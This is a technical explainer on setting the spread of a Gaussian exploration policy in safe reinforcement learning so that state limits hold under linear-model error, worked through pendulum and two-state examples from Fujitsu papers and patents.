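# Choosing the spread of a Gaussian exploration policy so that a system stays within its constraints under model error

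## The problem: exploring a physical system without breaking its limits

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule by trial and error. A program applies an input to a system, observes the next state and the cost incurred, and adjusts its rule to reduce the cost of later inputs. To find better inputs, it has to try some whose effects it does not yet know. A bad trial does little harm in a board game or a video game, because the game can start again, but it can damage physical equipment. Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues observe in *Model-plant mismatch compensation using reinforcement learning* that real robots usually cannot withstand exploratory actions and suffer damage. In the Fujitsu patent *Reinforcement learning method, recording medium, and reinforcement learning system*, Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) give two industrial examples, a server room that grows too warm for its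 servers and a windmill that turns fast enough to damage itself.

Safe exploration tries to keep such trials within stated limits during learning. One family of methods, which engineers at Fujitsu have worked on since 2019, draws each input from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and adjusts its width at every time step. The width is large when the predicted next state is far from every limit and small when it is near one. The prediction uses a linear approximation of the system and an upper bound on the approximation's error.

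### A pendulum with a speed limit

Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, test their version of the method on a simulated pendulum, a rigid rod that turns about one end. Two numbers make up its state x: the angle φ, measured from the upright position, and the rotating speed ζ. The input u is the torque at the pivot. At each step the controller reads the state, chooses a torque and applies it, then reads the new state and the cost. The cost is φ² + 0.1ζ² + 0.001u², with φ taken between −π and π, so it is lowest when the rod stands upright and still with no torque. Leaving aside random disturbances, the motion over one step of length T_s is

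next φ = φ + T_s ζ

next ζ = ζ + T_s (3g/2ℓ) sin φ + T_s (3/mℓ²) u

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ℓ the length of the rod and m its mass. The learner does not have these equations.

The angular velocity ζ must stay between −6 and 6 radians per second. A one-metre rod falling freely from upright reaches about 7.7 radians per second at the bottom, so the controller has to prevent some violations that gravity would cause even without exploration.

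### Why the inputs are random, and why Gaussian

A controller that always applies the torque it currently estimates to be best produces no data on whether another torque would work better. Reinforcement learners therefore add randomness. In state x, a Gaussian policy draws the input from a normal distribution with mean μ(x), which the learner adjusts during training, and covariance Σ. With a single input, Σ is the variance σ², where σ is the standard deviation. Either Σ or σ can be called the spread.

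The policy needs the random part of the input to learn. *Automatic Exploration Process Adjustment for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane, 2021) uses an actor-critic algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of future cost alongside the policy. When an input above the mean leads to a better result than estimated, the algorithm raises the mean for similar states, and it lowers the mean when the result is worse. The correction is proportional to u − μ(x), so the mean doesn't change if the input always equals it.

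Normal distributions are usually chosen because they are easy to sample from, but there is also a theoretical reason to use them. *Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou, 2020) considers a controller that maximizes expected reward plus a weight λ times the entropy of its input distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. At each state, the best density is proportional to exp(q(u)/λ), where q(u) consists of the terms in the optimality equation that depend on the input u. In the linear-quadratic problem, where the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic, q(u) is a quadratic that curves downwards, so the best density is normal. In the paper's simplest case, the reward is −(N/2)u² − Qu, with N positive, and the best distribution has mean −Q/N and variance λ/N. The mean is the input that a controller with full knowledge would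 apply, and λ affects only the variance.

This result supports using a Gaussian policy with a learned mean and a separate exploratory spread, but it doesn't justify everything safe exploration does with them. Wang and colleagues work in continuous time and note that nobody has derived the result in discrete time, where the Fujitsu method operates. They also warn that entropy is only one way to generate exploration and fails on some very simple problems. Their problem has no limits on the state, and its optimal variance is the same at every state, so the reason to vary the spread between states has to come from the limits.

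The normal distribution is also convenient for that purpose because any linear function of a normal variable is itself normal. If the next state is roughly linear in the input, the designer can work out how likely a given spread is to carry the state over a linear limit.

### Slow learning or violations

Suppose σ is fixed in advance at 5 newton-metres, for a rod of one kilogram and one metre whose controller acts twenty times a second. One newton-metre of torque changes the rod's speed by 0.15 radians per second in a step. If the mean torque is zero as the rod passes through the upright position, where gravity does not turn it, the next speed has a standard deviation of 0.75 radians per second. At 3 radians per second, the limit of 6 is four standard deviations away, and about one draw in 30,000 crosses it. At 5.5 radians per second, the limit is two thirds of a standard deviation away,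 and one draw in four crosses it. A σ small enough for 5.5 radians per second would confine the trials at 3 to a narrow band, for almost no gain in safety.

Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane found both difficulties in a simulation with two state variables, one input and the limit |x₁| ≤ 10. They ran 15,000 episodes of 15 steps, each starting from the state (5, 5), and required the limit to hold with probability at least 0.95 at every step. With σ fixed at 1, the system met that requirement, but the cumulative cost fell slowly. With σ fixed at 10, the cost fell quickly, but at some steps fewer than 95 per cent of the episodes were within the limit. When σ was reset at every step, the system learned quickly and met the requirement.

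The comparison does not isolate the effect of the spread, because episodes in the fixed-spread runs ended at the first violation and incurred a penalty for the remaining steps. The learning curves therefore reflect that rule as well as the spread. The reported results also include no fixed spread between 1 and 10, although the adjusted spread stayed between about 3.4 and 4.4 in the final episode. A fixed spread of 3.5 might have done nearly as well on this system, which spends little time near its limits.

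Okawa and colleagues discuss two other approaches in the patent. With a penalty for each violation, the learner can eventually find a rule that respects the limits, but the penalty does not prevent violations during learning. With an accurate model, the designer could compute safe inputs directly. Such a model is hard to obtain for many systems, and a complex one adds computation at every step.

### The system, the linear model and the chance constraint

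The general setting covers any system of the form

next state = f(x) + G(x)u + w

Here f is a vector of functions of the state, G is a matrix whose entries may also depend on the state, and w is a random disturbance, which the earlier of the two papers leaves out. Engineers call such a system input-affine: the state may enter in any nonlinear way, but the input enters only through multiplication by G(x). Both f and G are unknown. In their place the designer has a linear model with known matrices A and B, which predicts the next state, before any disturbance, as Ax + Bu. The model error is the difference between the two:

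e(x, u) = f(x) + G(x)u − (Ax + Bu)

For the pendulum, Okawa and colleagues obtain the linear model by dropping the gravity term. The model error is zero for the angle and T_s (3g/2ℓ) sin φ for the speed. Since a sine never exceeds 1 in size, the designer can bound the speed error by T_s (3g/2ℓ) without knowing the angle. For the one-metre rod at twenty steps a second, this bound is about 0.74 radians per second in a single step, an eighth of the permitted speed.

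Each state constraint has the form h_j·x ≤ d_j, where the vector h_j defines the restricted quantity and d_j is its limit. The pendulum has two constraints, with h₁ = (0, 1) and h₂ = (0, −1), and d = 6 for both. The states that meet all the constraints form the safe set. The error bound δ_j is a known upper limit on the size of h_j·e(x, u), which is the amount by which the model error moves the quantity restricted by constraint j.

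A normal distribution has no endpoints, so whenever the input affects a restricted quantity, any positive spread leaves some chance of a violation. The requirement has to be a probability. The chance constraint is

Pr{h_j·x ≤ d_j for all j} ≥ η

and it must hold for the state at every step after the start. The designer picks η, between 0.5 and 1, before learning begins. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint because all the limits must hold together at the same step. The word has nothing to do with several steps holding together, which is a much stronger demand.

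### Three meanings of safety

In much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning, "safe" has a different meaning. Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, requires the learner to keep the expected total of a safety cost over an episode below a set level. If that cost is 1 at each step with a violation and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted total is the number of violations. A per-step limit, such as the chance constraint above, instead sets a minimum probability of avoiding a violation at each step, while a whole-episode limit sets a minimum probability that no violation occurs during the episode.

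The distance between these is easy to underrate. Consider three controllers over episodes of 100 steps, all with the same average number of violations.

| When violations occur | Average number per episode | Lowest probability of staying within limits at any step | Probability of an episode without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same five steps in every episode | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Independently, with probability 0.05 at each step | 5 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
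| At all 100 steps, in one episode out of twenty | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A limit of five expected violations admits all three controllers. Requiring a probability of at least 0.95 of avoiding a violation at each step excludes the controller that fails at the same five steps every time, which is sensible if those steps are, for example, the start-up of a machine. But this requirement still admits a controller that completes an episode without a violation only six times in a thousand. The designer would need a per-step probability of 0.9995 to guarantee 0.95 over the whole episode from per-step guarantees alone, without assuming anything about how violations at different steps depend on one another.

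Okawa and colleagues object to constrained policy optimization because the probability it can control is taken across time steps. They add that, in practice, users often have to modify the optimization problem, so the probability they get depends on the solution of the modified problem. The per-step limit is stricter and also caps the expected number of violations at 1 − η times the number of steps. For equipment that a single violation could destroy, however, the whole-episode probability is the one that matters.

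### What the designer knows

The designer knows the linear model, the constraints and the error bounds, and can measure the state directly. The state starts inside the safe set. In the 2022 version, the disturbance is normally distributed, and the designer also knows its mean and covariance. Both papers require the input to affect every constrained quantity within one step, according to the linear model. Torque changes the pendulum's speed within one step, so a speed limit meets this requirement. A limit on its angle would not, because in this model torque affects the angle one step after it affects the speed.

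The designer does not know f, G or the cost function, and sees only the numerical value of each cost, after it is incurred. Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane present not needing this knowledge as an advantage over a 2019 method by Richard Cheng and colleagues, which requires complete knowledge of how the input acts on the system.

That advantage is limited because the error bound has to hold for every state and every input, and inputs drawn from a normal distribution can be arbitrarily large. If B is even slightly wrong about how the input affects a constrained quantity, the error grows in proportion to the input and has no finite bound. Taken literally, the assumptions allow f to be unknown but require B to match G exactly wherever a constraint depends on it. B and G are identical in all three systems that the two papers simulate.

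### Origin of the method

In *Development of Next-generation Control Technology by Combining Model-based Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Okawa (2023) recalls that soon after joining Fujitsu Laboratories in 2017, he concluded that reinforcement learning from data alone would be hard to apply to real control problems, chiefly because nobody could guarantee performance or safety during the trials. But control engineers often already have a simplified linear model, so he set out to use it.

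Two Fujitsu patents stem from Japanese applications filed on 4 March 2019. In one, Okawa and colleagues claim a method that narrows the range of inputs as the predicted risk rises and applies a predetermined input, such as zero, once the risk reaches a threshold. In the other, *Reinforcement learning method and reinforcement learning system*, Iwane, Shigezumi and colleagues (2023) switch between a learner and a second controller depending on whether the state meets the constraint. *Control Approach Combining Reinforcement Learning and Model-Based Control* by Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane (2019), a conference paper from June 2019, uses separate terms for designs in which a learner and a fixed controller take turns and designs in which both act at once.

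The method with a computed spread and a proof appeared in 2020, in a paper by Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane for the world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. It assumed that a zero input always keeps a safe state safe. That assumption fails for the pendulum, since near 6 radians per second gravity alone can push the speed over the limit. In the 2022 paper, Okawa and Sasaki, with Hitoshi Yanami and Toru Namerikawa, dropped the assumption, gave conditions for constructing other safe inputs, and added the random disturbance. Both papers test the method only in simulation, and Okawa and colleagues list real environments as future work.

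## From predicted risk to a permitted spread

Before drawing an input, the controller uses the current state x, the policy's mean input μ for that state, and the linear model to compute the largest standard deviation σ for which the limits still hold at the next step with the required probability. The derivation below follows the 2020 version of the method, which has no random disturbance. This version draws each component of the input independently with the same standard deviation, so the covariance is Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix.

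### The rule for one constraint

The next state is Ax + Bu + e(x, u). Writing the input as its mean plus a random part, u = μ + v, gives the next value of the quantity that constraint j restricts:

h_j·(next state) = h_j·(Ax + Bμ) + h_j·Bv + h_j·e(x, u)

The controller can compute the predicted value h_j·(Ax + Bμ) exactly. The term h_j·Bv is random, and its distribution depends on σ. The effect of the model error, h_j·e(x, u), is unknown but cannot exceed δ_j. The constraint therefore holds whenever

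h_j·Bv ≤ d_j − h_j·(Ax + Bμ) − δ_j

The right-hand side is the margin m_j, the distance from the predicted value to the limit minus the error bound δ_j. The argument holds even if the model error depends on the input, because δ_j bounds the error at every input the controller could draw.

Since h_j·Bv is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, it is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖h_jᵀB‖. Each entry of h_jᵀB is how far one unit of the corresponding input moves the restricted quantity in one step, and ‖h_jᵀB‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the pendulum's speed, the only entry is 0.15 radians per second per newton-metre of torque.

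A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s stays at or below m with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Constraint j therefore holds with probability at least q if Φ(m_j / (σ‖h_jᵀB‖)) ≥ q. Solving for σ gives the permitted spread:

σ ≤ m_j / (‖h_jᵀB‖ Φ⁻¹(q))

The quantile factor Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations that must fit inside the margin. It is 1.64 for a probability of 0.95, 2.33 for 0.99 and 3.09 for 0.999. Reducing the permitted violations from one in twenty to one in a thousand therefore reduces the permitted spread by a little less than half. The spread shrinks much less than the violation rate because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. The randomness here is normal by design, since it comes from the controller's own random number generator, whereas normality is often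 a doubtful assumption in engineering.

The last step of the derivation holds only if the margin is positive and q is above 0.5. At q = 0.5 the factor is zero and the rule permits any spread, because a normal variable centred inside a limit crosses it less than half the time, however wide the distribution. If the margin is zero or negative, no positive σ satisfies the condition, and the controller has to use a fallback input.

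### Several constraints

A single σ has to satisfy every constraint, so the controller computes the permitted value for each one and takes the smallest:

σ = min over j of m_j / (‖h_jᵀB‖ Φ⁻¹(q))

The constraint with the smallest margin does not always limit the spread most. A limit 8 units away on a quantity that moves 1 unit per unit of input permits a smaller spread than a limit 2 units away on a quantity that moves 0.1 units per unit of input.

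In the 2020 paper, Okawa and colleagues take the minimum over possible errors as well. They assume a bound on the error in each of the n state variables and check all 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which is over a million for 20 state variables. This check is unnecessary because the worst combination for constraint j is always the one in which every error pushes towards the limit. The controller can therefore set δ_j to the sum of the error bounds, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding entry of h_j.

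Taking the minimum ensures that each constraint holds with probability q, but the chance constraint requires all of them to hold at once. Two limits that each hold with probability 0.95 may both hold with a probability of only 0.90. Okawa and colleagues close this gap with Bonferroni's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If all n_c constraints must hold together with probability p, the permitted risk is 1 − p, and each constraint receives an equal share of it:

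q = 1 − (1 − p)/n_c

The inequality holds whether or not violations of different limits tend to coincide, so the designer does not need to know if they do. The permitted spread shrinks slowly with the number of constraints, as the following figures for p = 0.95 show.

| Constraints | Required probability for each, q | Quantile factor | Spread, relative to one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.64 | 100% |
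| 2 | 0.975 | 1.96 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.9875 | 2.24 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 2.58 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 3.29 | 50% |

Some of this reduction in spread can be unnecessary. Suppose ten temperature sensors stand side by side in a server room, each with its own limit. Their readings will exceed those limits at nearly the same moments, so the probability of any violation is hardly greater than for a single sensor, yet the tenfold division still reduces the spread by 36 per cent. A designer should remove redundant limits before applying the formula.

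The inequality allows unequal shares. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) lets the designer divide a single risk budget among constraints or time steps, provided that the shares do not exceed the budget in total. Dividing it among time steps gives a guarantee for the whole episode. For two constraints, 100 steps and a permitted risk of 0.05 for the entire episode, equal division gives each constraint 0.00025 at each step, and the quantile factor is 3.48. If a risk of 0.05 is permitted at each step instead, the factor is 1.96. The whole-episode guarantee therefore reduces the spread by 44 per cent, which seems modest for a much stronger guarantee, as long as the fallback inputs are equally reliable.

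### The two-state example

The simulated system in the 2020 paper has two state variables and one input:

next x₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.4 sin x₂ + u

next x₂ = −0.1x₂ + 0.2 cos x₁ − 0.2 + u

Okawa and colleagues obtain the linear model by keeping only the terms proportional to the state and the input. This makes A the diagonal matrix diag(0.3, −0.1) and B the column b = (1, 1). The limit |x₁| ≤ 10 is equivalent to two constraints, x₁ ≤ 10 and −x₁ ≤ 10. The omitted term 0.4 sin x₂ never exceeds 0.4 in size, so the error bound is 0.4 for both constraints.

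A return to the safe set can take two steps, so Okawa and colleagues raise the required probability from 0.95 to √0.95, or about 0.975. Halving the remaining risk of 0.0253 gives q ≈ 0.987 for each constraint and a quantile factor of about 2.24.

Suppose the state is (5, 5) and the mean input is zero. The linear model predicts x₁ = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The margin to the upper limit is 10 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 8.1, and the margin to the lower limit is 10 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 11.1. One unit of input moves x₁ by one unit, so ‖h_jᵀB‖ = 1. The largest permitted standard deviation is 8.1/2.24 ≈ 3.6 for the upper limit and about 5.0 for the lower limit, so the controller uses the smaller value, 3.6.

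The result depends on the policy's mean as much as on the state. With x₁ still at 5, different means give these spreads:

| Mean input μ | Predicted x₁ | Smaller margin | Permitted σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 9.6 | 4.29 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 8.1 | 9.6 | 0 | none |

In this system, the smaller of the two margins is at most 9.6, so the spread is at most 4.29 for any state and policy.

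The true equations show how cautious the rule is. At (5, 5) the omitted sine term adds 0.38 to x₁, close to the worst case of 0.4. With σ = 3.62, the next x₁ has a 1.25 per cent chance of exceeding 10 and a 0.05 per cent chance of falling below −10. The total of 1.3 per cent is about half the permitted 2.5 per cent.

The gap comes from dividing the risk equally, which reserves half of it for a lower limit that x₁ is very unlikely to violate. Bonferroni's inequality does not contribute, because a single value of x₁ cannot violate both limits and the probability of a violation is therefore exactly the sum of the two probabilities. If the controller instead chose the σ at which the two probabilities add up to 0.0253, still assuming the worst error for each limit, σ would be about 4.03, or 11 per cent larger. The same improvement is available whenever there is only one input. However many constraints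 there are, only the nearest limit in each direction matters, and the controller can calculate the probability of staying between those two limits without any inequality.

### Constraints that the input does not reach in one step

The rule divides by ‖h_jᵀB‖, so this number must not be zero. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Okawa and colleagues show that when it is zero, the random part of the input has no effect on the restricted quantity at the next step, so σ drops out of the condition, leaving h_j·Ax + δ_j ≤ d_j. If the current state meets this condition, the constraint will hold at the next step whatever the input; otherwise, no input chosen now can ensure that it does.

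The pendulum's angle shows why both papers exclude such constraints. Suppose the angle must stay below 0.5 radians, the speed has no limit, and the rod is at 0.3 radians and moving at 1 radian per second. The next angle will be 0.35 with any torque, so a rule that checks only the next step does not restrict the spread. If the controller draws a torque of 30 newton-metres, the speed rises to about 5.7 radians per second. One step later the angle is about 0.64, and no torque applied in between can prevent this.

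Predicting two steps ahead extends the derivation to such a case, with A² replacing A and AB replacing B. The second input drops out because it cannot affect the angle in time, and the error bound must cover the errors of both steps. Neither paper extends the spread rule this way.

However, the assumption excludes only an exact zero, and whether an entry is exactly zero can depend on how the designer approximates the motion. The pendulum equations hold the speed constant while updating the angle. A more accurate model would include the acceleration during the step, so one newton-metre would move the angle by 0.00375 radians within that step. The angle limit would then satisfy the assumption, but the rule would permit very large torques because the divisor is so small. By the end of the next step, the same torque would have moved the angle three times as far. The controller could brake in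 the meantime, so the guarantee would depend largely on whether a strong enough fallback input exists. A designer should therefore compare an input's effect after one step with its effect a few steps later before relying on the rule.

### The patented form

*Reinforcement learning method, recording medium, and reinforcement learning system* (US patent 11543789) describes the same calculation in terms of a degree of risk. In its first claim, described earlier, the range of inputs narrows as the risk rises, and the computer uses a predetermined input when the risk reaches a threshold. The computer calculates the degree of risk from a predicted future state. Below the threshold, it draws the input at random, subject to a requirement on the probability of meeting the constraint.

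This claim includes no normal distribution, linear model or error bound, which appear only in the later claims and the description. Its wording seems broad enough to cover, for example, a uniform draw from an interval that shrinks near a limit. Other claims cover specific uses, including air conditioning, industrial robots, and wind turbines in which the input is the generator's torque.

In the worked version, the degree of risk is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative while the worst predicted state is inside the limit and reaches zero at the limit. The threshold and the predetermined input are both zero. Below the threshold, σ is the absolute value of the degree of risk divided by ‖h_jᵀB‖ Φ⁻¹(q), as in the rule above. The range narrows in proportion to the margin until only the mean is left, and at the threshold the input jumps from the mean to zero. In the two-state example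 with x₁ = 5, it jumps from about 8.1 to 0. A designer could make the switch happen sooner by choosing a threshold below zero, which the claim allows.

The patent also uses the two-state example, but with q = 0.975 instead of 0.987. It divides the permitted risk of 0.05 between the two limits and does not account for a return to the safe set, because its simulated episodes end at the first violation. At (5, 5) with a mean of zero, this raises σ from 3.62 to 4.13.

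The inventors also ran a version that left the risk undivided, so that each limit separately had to hold with probability 0.95. At the first step, this version permits a spread of 4.92, and the calculated probability that the system leaves the interval is 0.058, above the allowed 0.05. Dividing the risk lowers that probability to 0.027.

### Other measures of risk

The method uses the margin as its measure of risk and a violation probability as its requirement. A designer could also measure risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is common in finance and summarizes the worst outcomes. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) defines it for a continuous random quantity as the average of all values beyond a given quantile. The patent cites a 2015 method by Tyler Summers and colleagues, which applies CVaR to power grids, as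 an example of a method that needs an accurate model.

The margin does not measure how widely the next state will scatter, so two situations with the same margin can carry very different risks if the input affects the restricted quantity more strongly in one of them. A controller that required only a positive margin would have a criterion for when to stop exploring but no basis for choosing σ.

A limit on the violation probability provides that basis, since it requires the margin to be at least Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations. However, it treats small and large violations alike. A limit on CVaR accounts for their size by requiring that the average of the worst 1 − q fraction of outcomes not exceed the constraint's limit.

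For a standard normal variable, the mean of the values beyond the quantile z = Φ⁻¹(q) is φ(z)/(1 − q), where φ is the normal density. This follows because the integral of tφ(t) from z to infinity is φ(z). In the two-state example, z is 2.24, φ(z) is 0.0327 and 1 − q is 0.0127, so the margin must be 2.58 standard deviations instead of 2.24.

| Requirement | Standard deviations inside the margin | Permitted σ at (5, 5) with μ = 0 |
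|---|---|---|
| Positive margin only | any number above 0 | no upper limit |
| Violation probability at most 0.0127 | 2.24 | 3.62 |
| Mean of the worst 1.27 per cent within the limit | 2.58 | 3.13 |

CVaR reduces the spread by 13 per cent, but for this method using it is equivalent to choosing a larger q. Both requirements compare the margin with a fixed number of standard deviations, and a plain probability requirement of 0.995 would also give a factor of about 2.58. CVaR provides a reason for choosing that factor, because it accounts for the size of violations. With σ = 3.62 and the worst model error, a state that crosses the upper limit exceeds it by 1.26 units on average. This average matters if damage grows with the size of the violation, and the violation probability does not measure it.

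The choice between CVaR and the quantile would matter more if the exploratory part of the input were not normal. Norton and colleagues stress that CVaR, unlike the quantile, reflects the size of rare, large losses. By their formulas, the CVaR of a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with shape parameter 2 is twice the corresponding quantile. For the normal distribution in the example, it is 1.16 times the quantile.

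The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) gives two more reasons for using CVaR, but neither matters much here. The first is that CVaR is easier to optimize. This is an advantage in general, but with a normal distribution and linear constraints, both requirements reduce to the same simple inequality. The second is that CVaR equals the worst expected value over a family of probability distributions, which protects a designer who is unsure of the distribution. Here the distribution of the exploratory input is known, and the error bound accounts for the uncertainty about the system.

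### Several inputs and the shape of the spread

Giving several inputs the same standard deviation is an arbitrary choice. One example in the patent is a server-room cooler whose inputs are a set temperature and an air volume. If both have the same σ, one degree counts as much as one unit of air volume, so measuring the air in different units would change how widely the controller explores.

For a general covariance matrix Σ, the variance of h_j·Bv is a_jᵀΣa_j, where a_j = Bᵀh_j. The condition for constraint j becomes

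√(a_jᵀΣa_j) ≤ m_j / Φ⁻¹(q)

In the 2020 paper, Okawa and colleagues derive this condition but remark that it is difficult to derive a Σ that satisfies it, and they restrict the method to equal spreads. In the 2022 paper, they allow any Σ that meets a similar inequality but give no rule for choosing one. A small enough multiple of any covariance matrix satisfies the condition, so it is easy to find a Σ that works but harder to choose a good one.

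That problem has a convenient form, although neither paper uses it. Squaring both sides gives

a_jᵀΣa_j ≤ (m_j / Φ⁻¹(q))²

The policy has already fixed the mean for this step, so the right-hand side is a known number. The left-hand side is linear in the entries of Σ. For example, with two inputs and a_j = (a, b), it is a²Σ₁₁ + 2abΣ₁₂ + b²Σ₂₂. Each constraint therefore gives a linear inequality in the entries of the covariance matrix.

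The controller can choose among the permitted covariance matrices by maximizing the entropy of the input distribution, which Wang and colleagues also use to measure exploration. Apart from a constant, the entropy of a normal distribution is half of log det Σ, the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix. This function is concave, so maximizing it under linear limits is a convex problem, and standard software can find the global optimum. The solution is the largest ellipsoid centred on the mean that fits between the limits. It does not depend on the units of the inputs, because changing a unit only adds a constant to log det Σ.

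The linear form requires a fixed error bound. If the bound grew with the size of the input, it would also grow with Σ, and the right-hand side would no longer be constant.

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, use the same linear form for a related purpose. They control a linear system with unknown matrices and normally distributed disturbances by choosing a target for the long-run joint covariance of the state and input. Their chance constraints become linear limits on this covariance matrix, and they choose the matrix by semidefinite programming, a standard method for convex problems whose unknown is a matrix. They minimize cost rather than maximize entropy, and each constraint has its own probability, so they don't need to divide the risk among the constraints. Their work shows that optimizing a covariance matrix under chance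 constraints can be practical, but it does not test the entropy criterion.

Maximizing log det Σ can allow much more exploration than using equal spreads. The 2022 paper includes a simulated robot arm with two joints, each moved by its own voltage and subject to a speed limit. Suppose that at some step the limits permit a standard deviation of 1 for the first voltage and 5 for the second. Equal spreads would both have to be 1. Maximizing log det Σ gives 1 and 5, with no correlation, and the ellipse that contains a given share of the inputs has five times the area. With a quantile factor of 2.24, equal spreads would leave the second joint's limit more than 11 standard deviations away, so it would practically never be violated. The shaped spread uses the risk already allotted to that limit under Bonferroni's inequality, so violations become more frequent but stay within the permitted total.

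The entropy has no maximum if the inputs can change in some direction without affecting any constrained quantity. For example, suppose two identical heaters warm a room that has a temperature limit. The temperature depends on the sum of their outputs, so it does not change if one output rises by as much as the other falls. The constraint therefore allows unlimited spread in that direction, and log det Σ can grow without bound. The designer has to add a cap, such as a maximum standard deviation in any direction. Hutchinson and colleagues likewise cap the trace of their matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries.

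If the temperature limit permits a standard deviation of 1 for the sum of the two heater outputs, and the outputs vary independently and equally, each can have a standard deviation of at most 0.71. If the standard deviation in any direction is instead capped at 5, the best Σ that still meets the temperature limit gives each heater a standard deviation of about 3.6, with a correlation of −0.96. The controller then tries many ways of sharing the heat between the two heaters while the total barely changes. The cap should reflect what the equipment can tolerate, because changing the outputs in a direction that no constraint restricts at the next step may still affect a constrained variable later.

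Solving a convex problem at every step takes more computation than one division per constraint, and Okawa and colleagues already warn that the cost of their simpler calculations may be a problem on embedded controllers. A cheaper option is to fix the shape in advance and adjust only its size. The designer chooses a covariance matrix Σ₀ that reflects the units and useful ranges of the inputs, and at each step the controller multiplies it by the largest number c that satisfies every constraint:

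c = min over j of (m_j / Φ⁻¹(q))² / (a_jᵀΣ₀a_j)

With Σ₀ = I, this is the 2020 rule. For the robot arm, a Σ₀ with standard deviations in the ratio 1 to 5 gives the same spread as the full optimization at the step described above. It does worse than the full optimization when the joints approach their limits at different times, because a small margin for one joint then reduces the exploration of both.

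## How errors in the linear model reduce the spread

The rule for the spread treats whatever the linear model omits as if it pushed the state towards every limit by the full amount of the error bound. For the constraint that determines the spread, an error bound of δ_j lowers the permitted standard deviation by

δ_j / (‖h_jᵀB‖ Φ⁻¹(q))

In the two-state example, the bound of 0.4 costs 0.18, so the permitted σ at (5, 5) with a mean input of zero falls from 3.80 to 3.62. The pendulum loses far more. Leave random disturbances aside and require both speed limits to hold together with probability 0.95, which gives a quantile factor of 1.96. One newton-metre changes the speed by 0.15 radians per second, and the error bound is 0.735 radians per second, so the loss is 2.5 newton-metres. With a mean torque of zero, the permitted spreads are:

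| Speed (radians per second) | σ if the error bound were 0 | σ with the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 5.5 | 1.7 | none |

The loss is the same at every speed, so it hardly matters far from the limit and ends exploration altogether close to it.

### Bounding each variable or each constraint

In their 2020 paper, Okawa and colleagues bound the error in each state variable separately, but in their 2022 paper they bound h_j·e(x, u) directly, which they describe as a weaker assumption.

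The 2020 version is weaker because it needs a finite bound for every state variable, including those that appear in no constraint, and because it misses errors that cancel. Suppose two identical rooms share a wall, and an error in the modeled heat flow through it leaves one room up to 0.3 degrees warmer than predicted and the other cooler by the same amount. If the constraint limits the average temperature, the two errors cancel and δ_j is zero, but averaging the separate bounds gives 0.3 degrees.

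Both versions bound the absolute value of the error, although only an error towards the limit can cause a violation. In the two-state example, the model omits the term 0.2 cos x₁ − 0.2 from the second variable. This term lies between −0.4 and 0, and the 2020 paper gives it a bound of 0.4. An upper limit on x₂ would need no allowance for it, because it never raises x₂ above the prediction. A designer who prefers a symmetric bound could subtract 0.2 from every prediction of x₂, which would leave an error of 0.2 cos x₁ and halve the bound to 0.2. The derivation of the spread does not rule out such a constant.

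### Where the bounds come from

Like the pendulum's bound, all the error bounds in the two papers follow from the fact that a sine or cosine never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The linear model of the robot arm in the 2022 paper omits gravity, which changes each joint's speed in proportion to the cosine of its angle. The paper's parameters give an error bound of 1.15 radians per second per step for the first joint and 0.40 for the second. Both joint speeds must stay within 6 radians per second.

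Without such a formula, a designer may still know how quickly the error can change. If the error along a constraint is zero at the origin and changes by at most L (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, it is at most L‖x‖ at state x. In the two-state example, the error in x₁ depends only on x₂ and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.4, so the bound is 0.4|x₂|. For x₂ = 0.5 this is 0.2, half the bound from the sine. At (5, 5) it is 2, five times the bound from the sine, which lowers the permitted σ from 3.62 to 2.91. A Lipschitz bound therefore works best near a point where the designer knows the error.

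A measurement can provide such a point. If an earlier step revealed the error at one state, the error at a new state can exceed it by at most L times the distance between the two states. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) lists several published allowances for model error, two of which use recorded data and Lipschitz constants in this way. One of these two also grows with the distance between the new input and a recorded one. That is reasonable for a real system, but it conflicts with the assumption that a single number bounds the error for every input.

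### Inputs without a limit

Because the error bound has to hold for every input, B must match G exactly wherever a constraint depends on it. To see why, split the model error into two parts:

e(x, u) = (f(x) − Ax) + (G(x) − B)u

The first part is the drift error, which depends only on the state. The second is the gain error, which is the model's error in the effect of the input. At a fixed state, let g = h_jᵀ(G(x) − B), a row vector with one entry per input. If any entry is nonzero, then under the input u = t gᵀ the gain error moves the constrained quantity by t‖g‖², which exceeds any bound once t is large enough. A finite δ_j therefore exists only if h_jᵀG(x) = h_jᵀB at every state.

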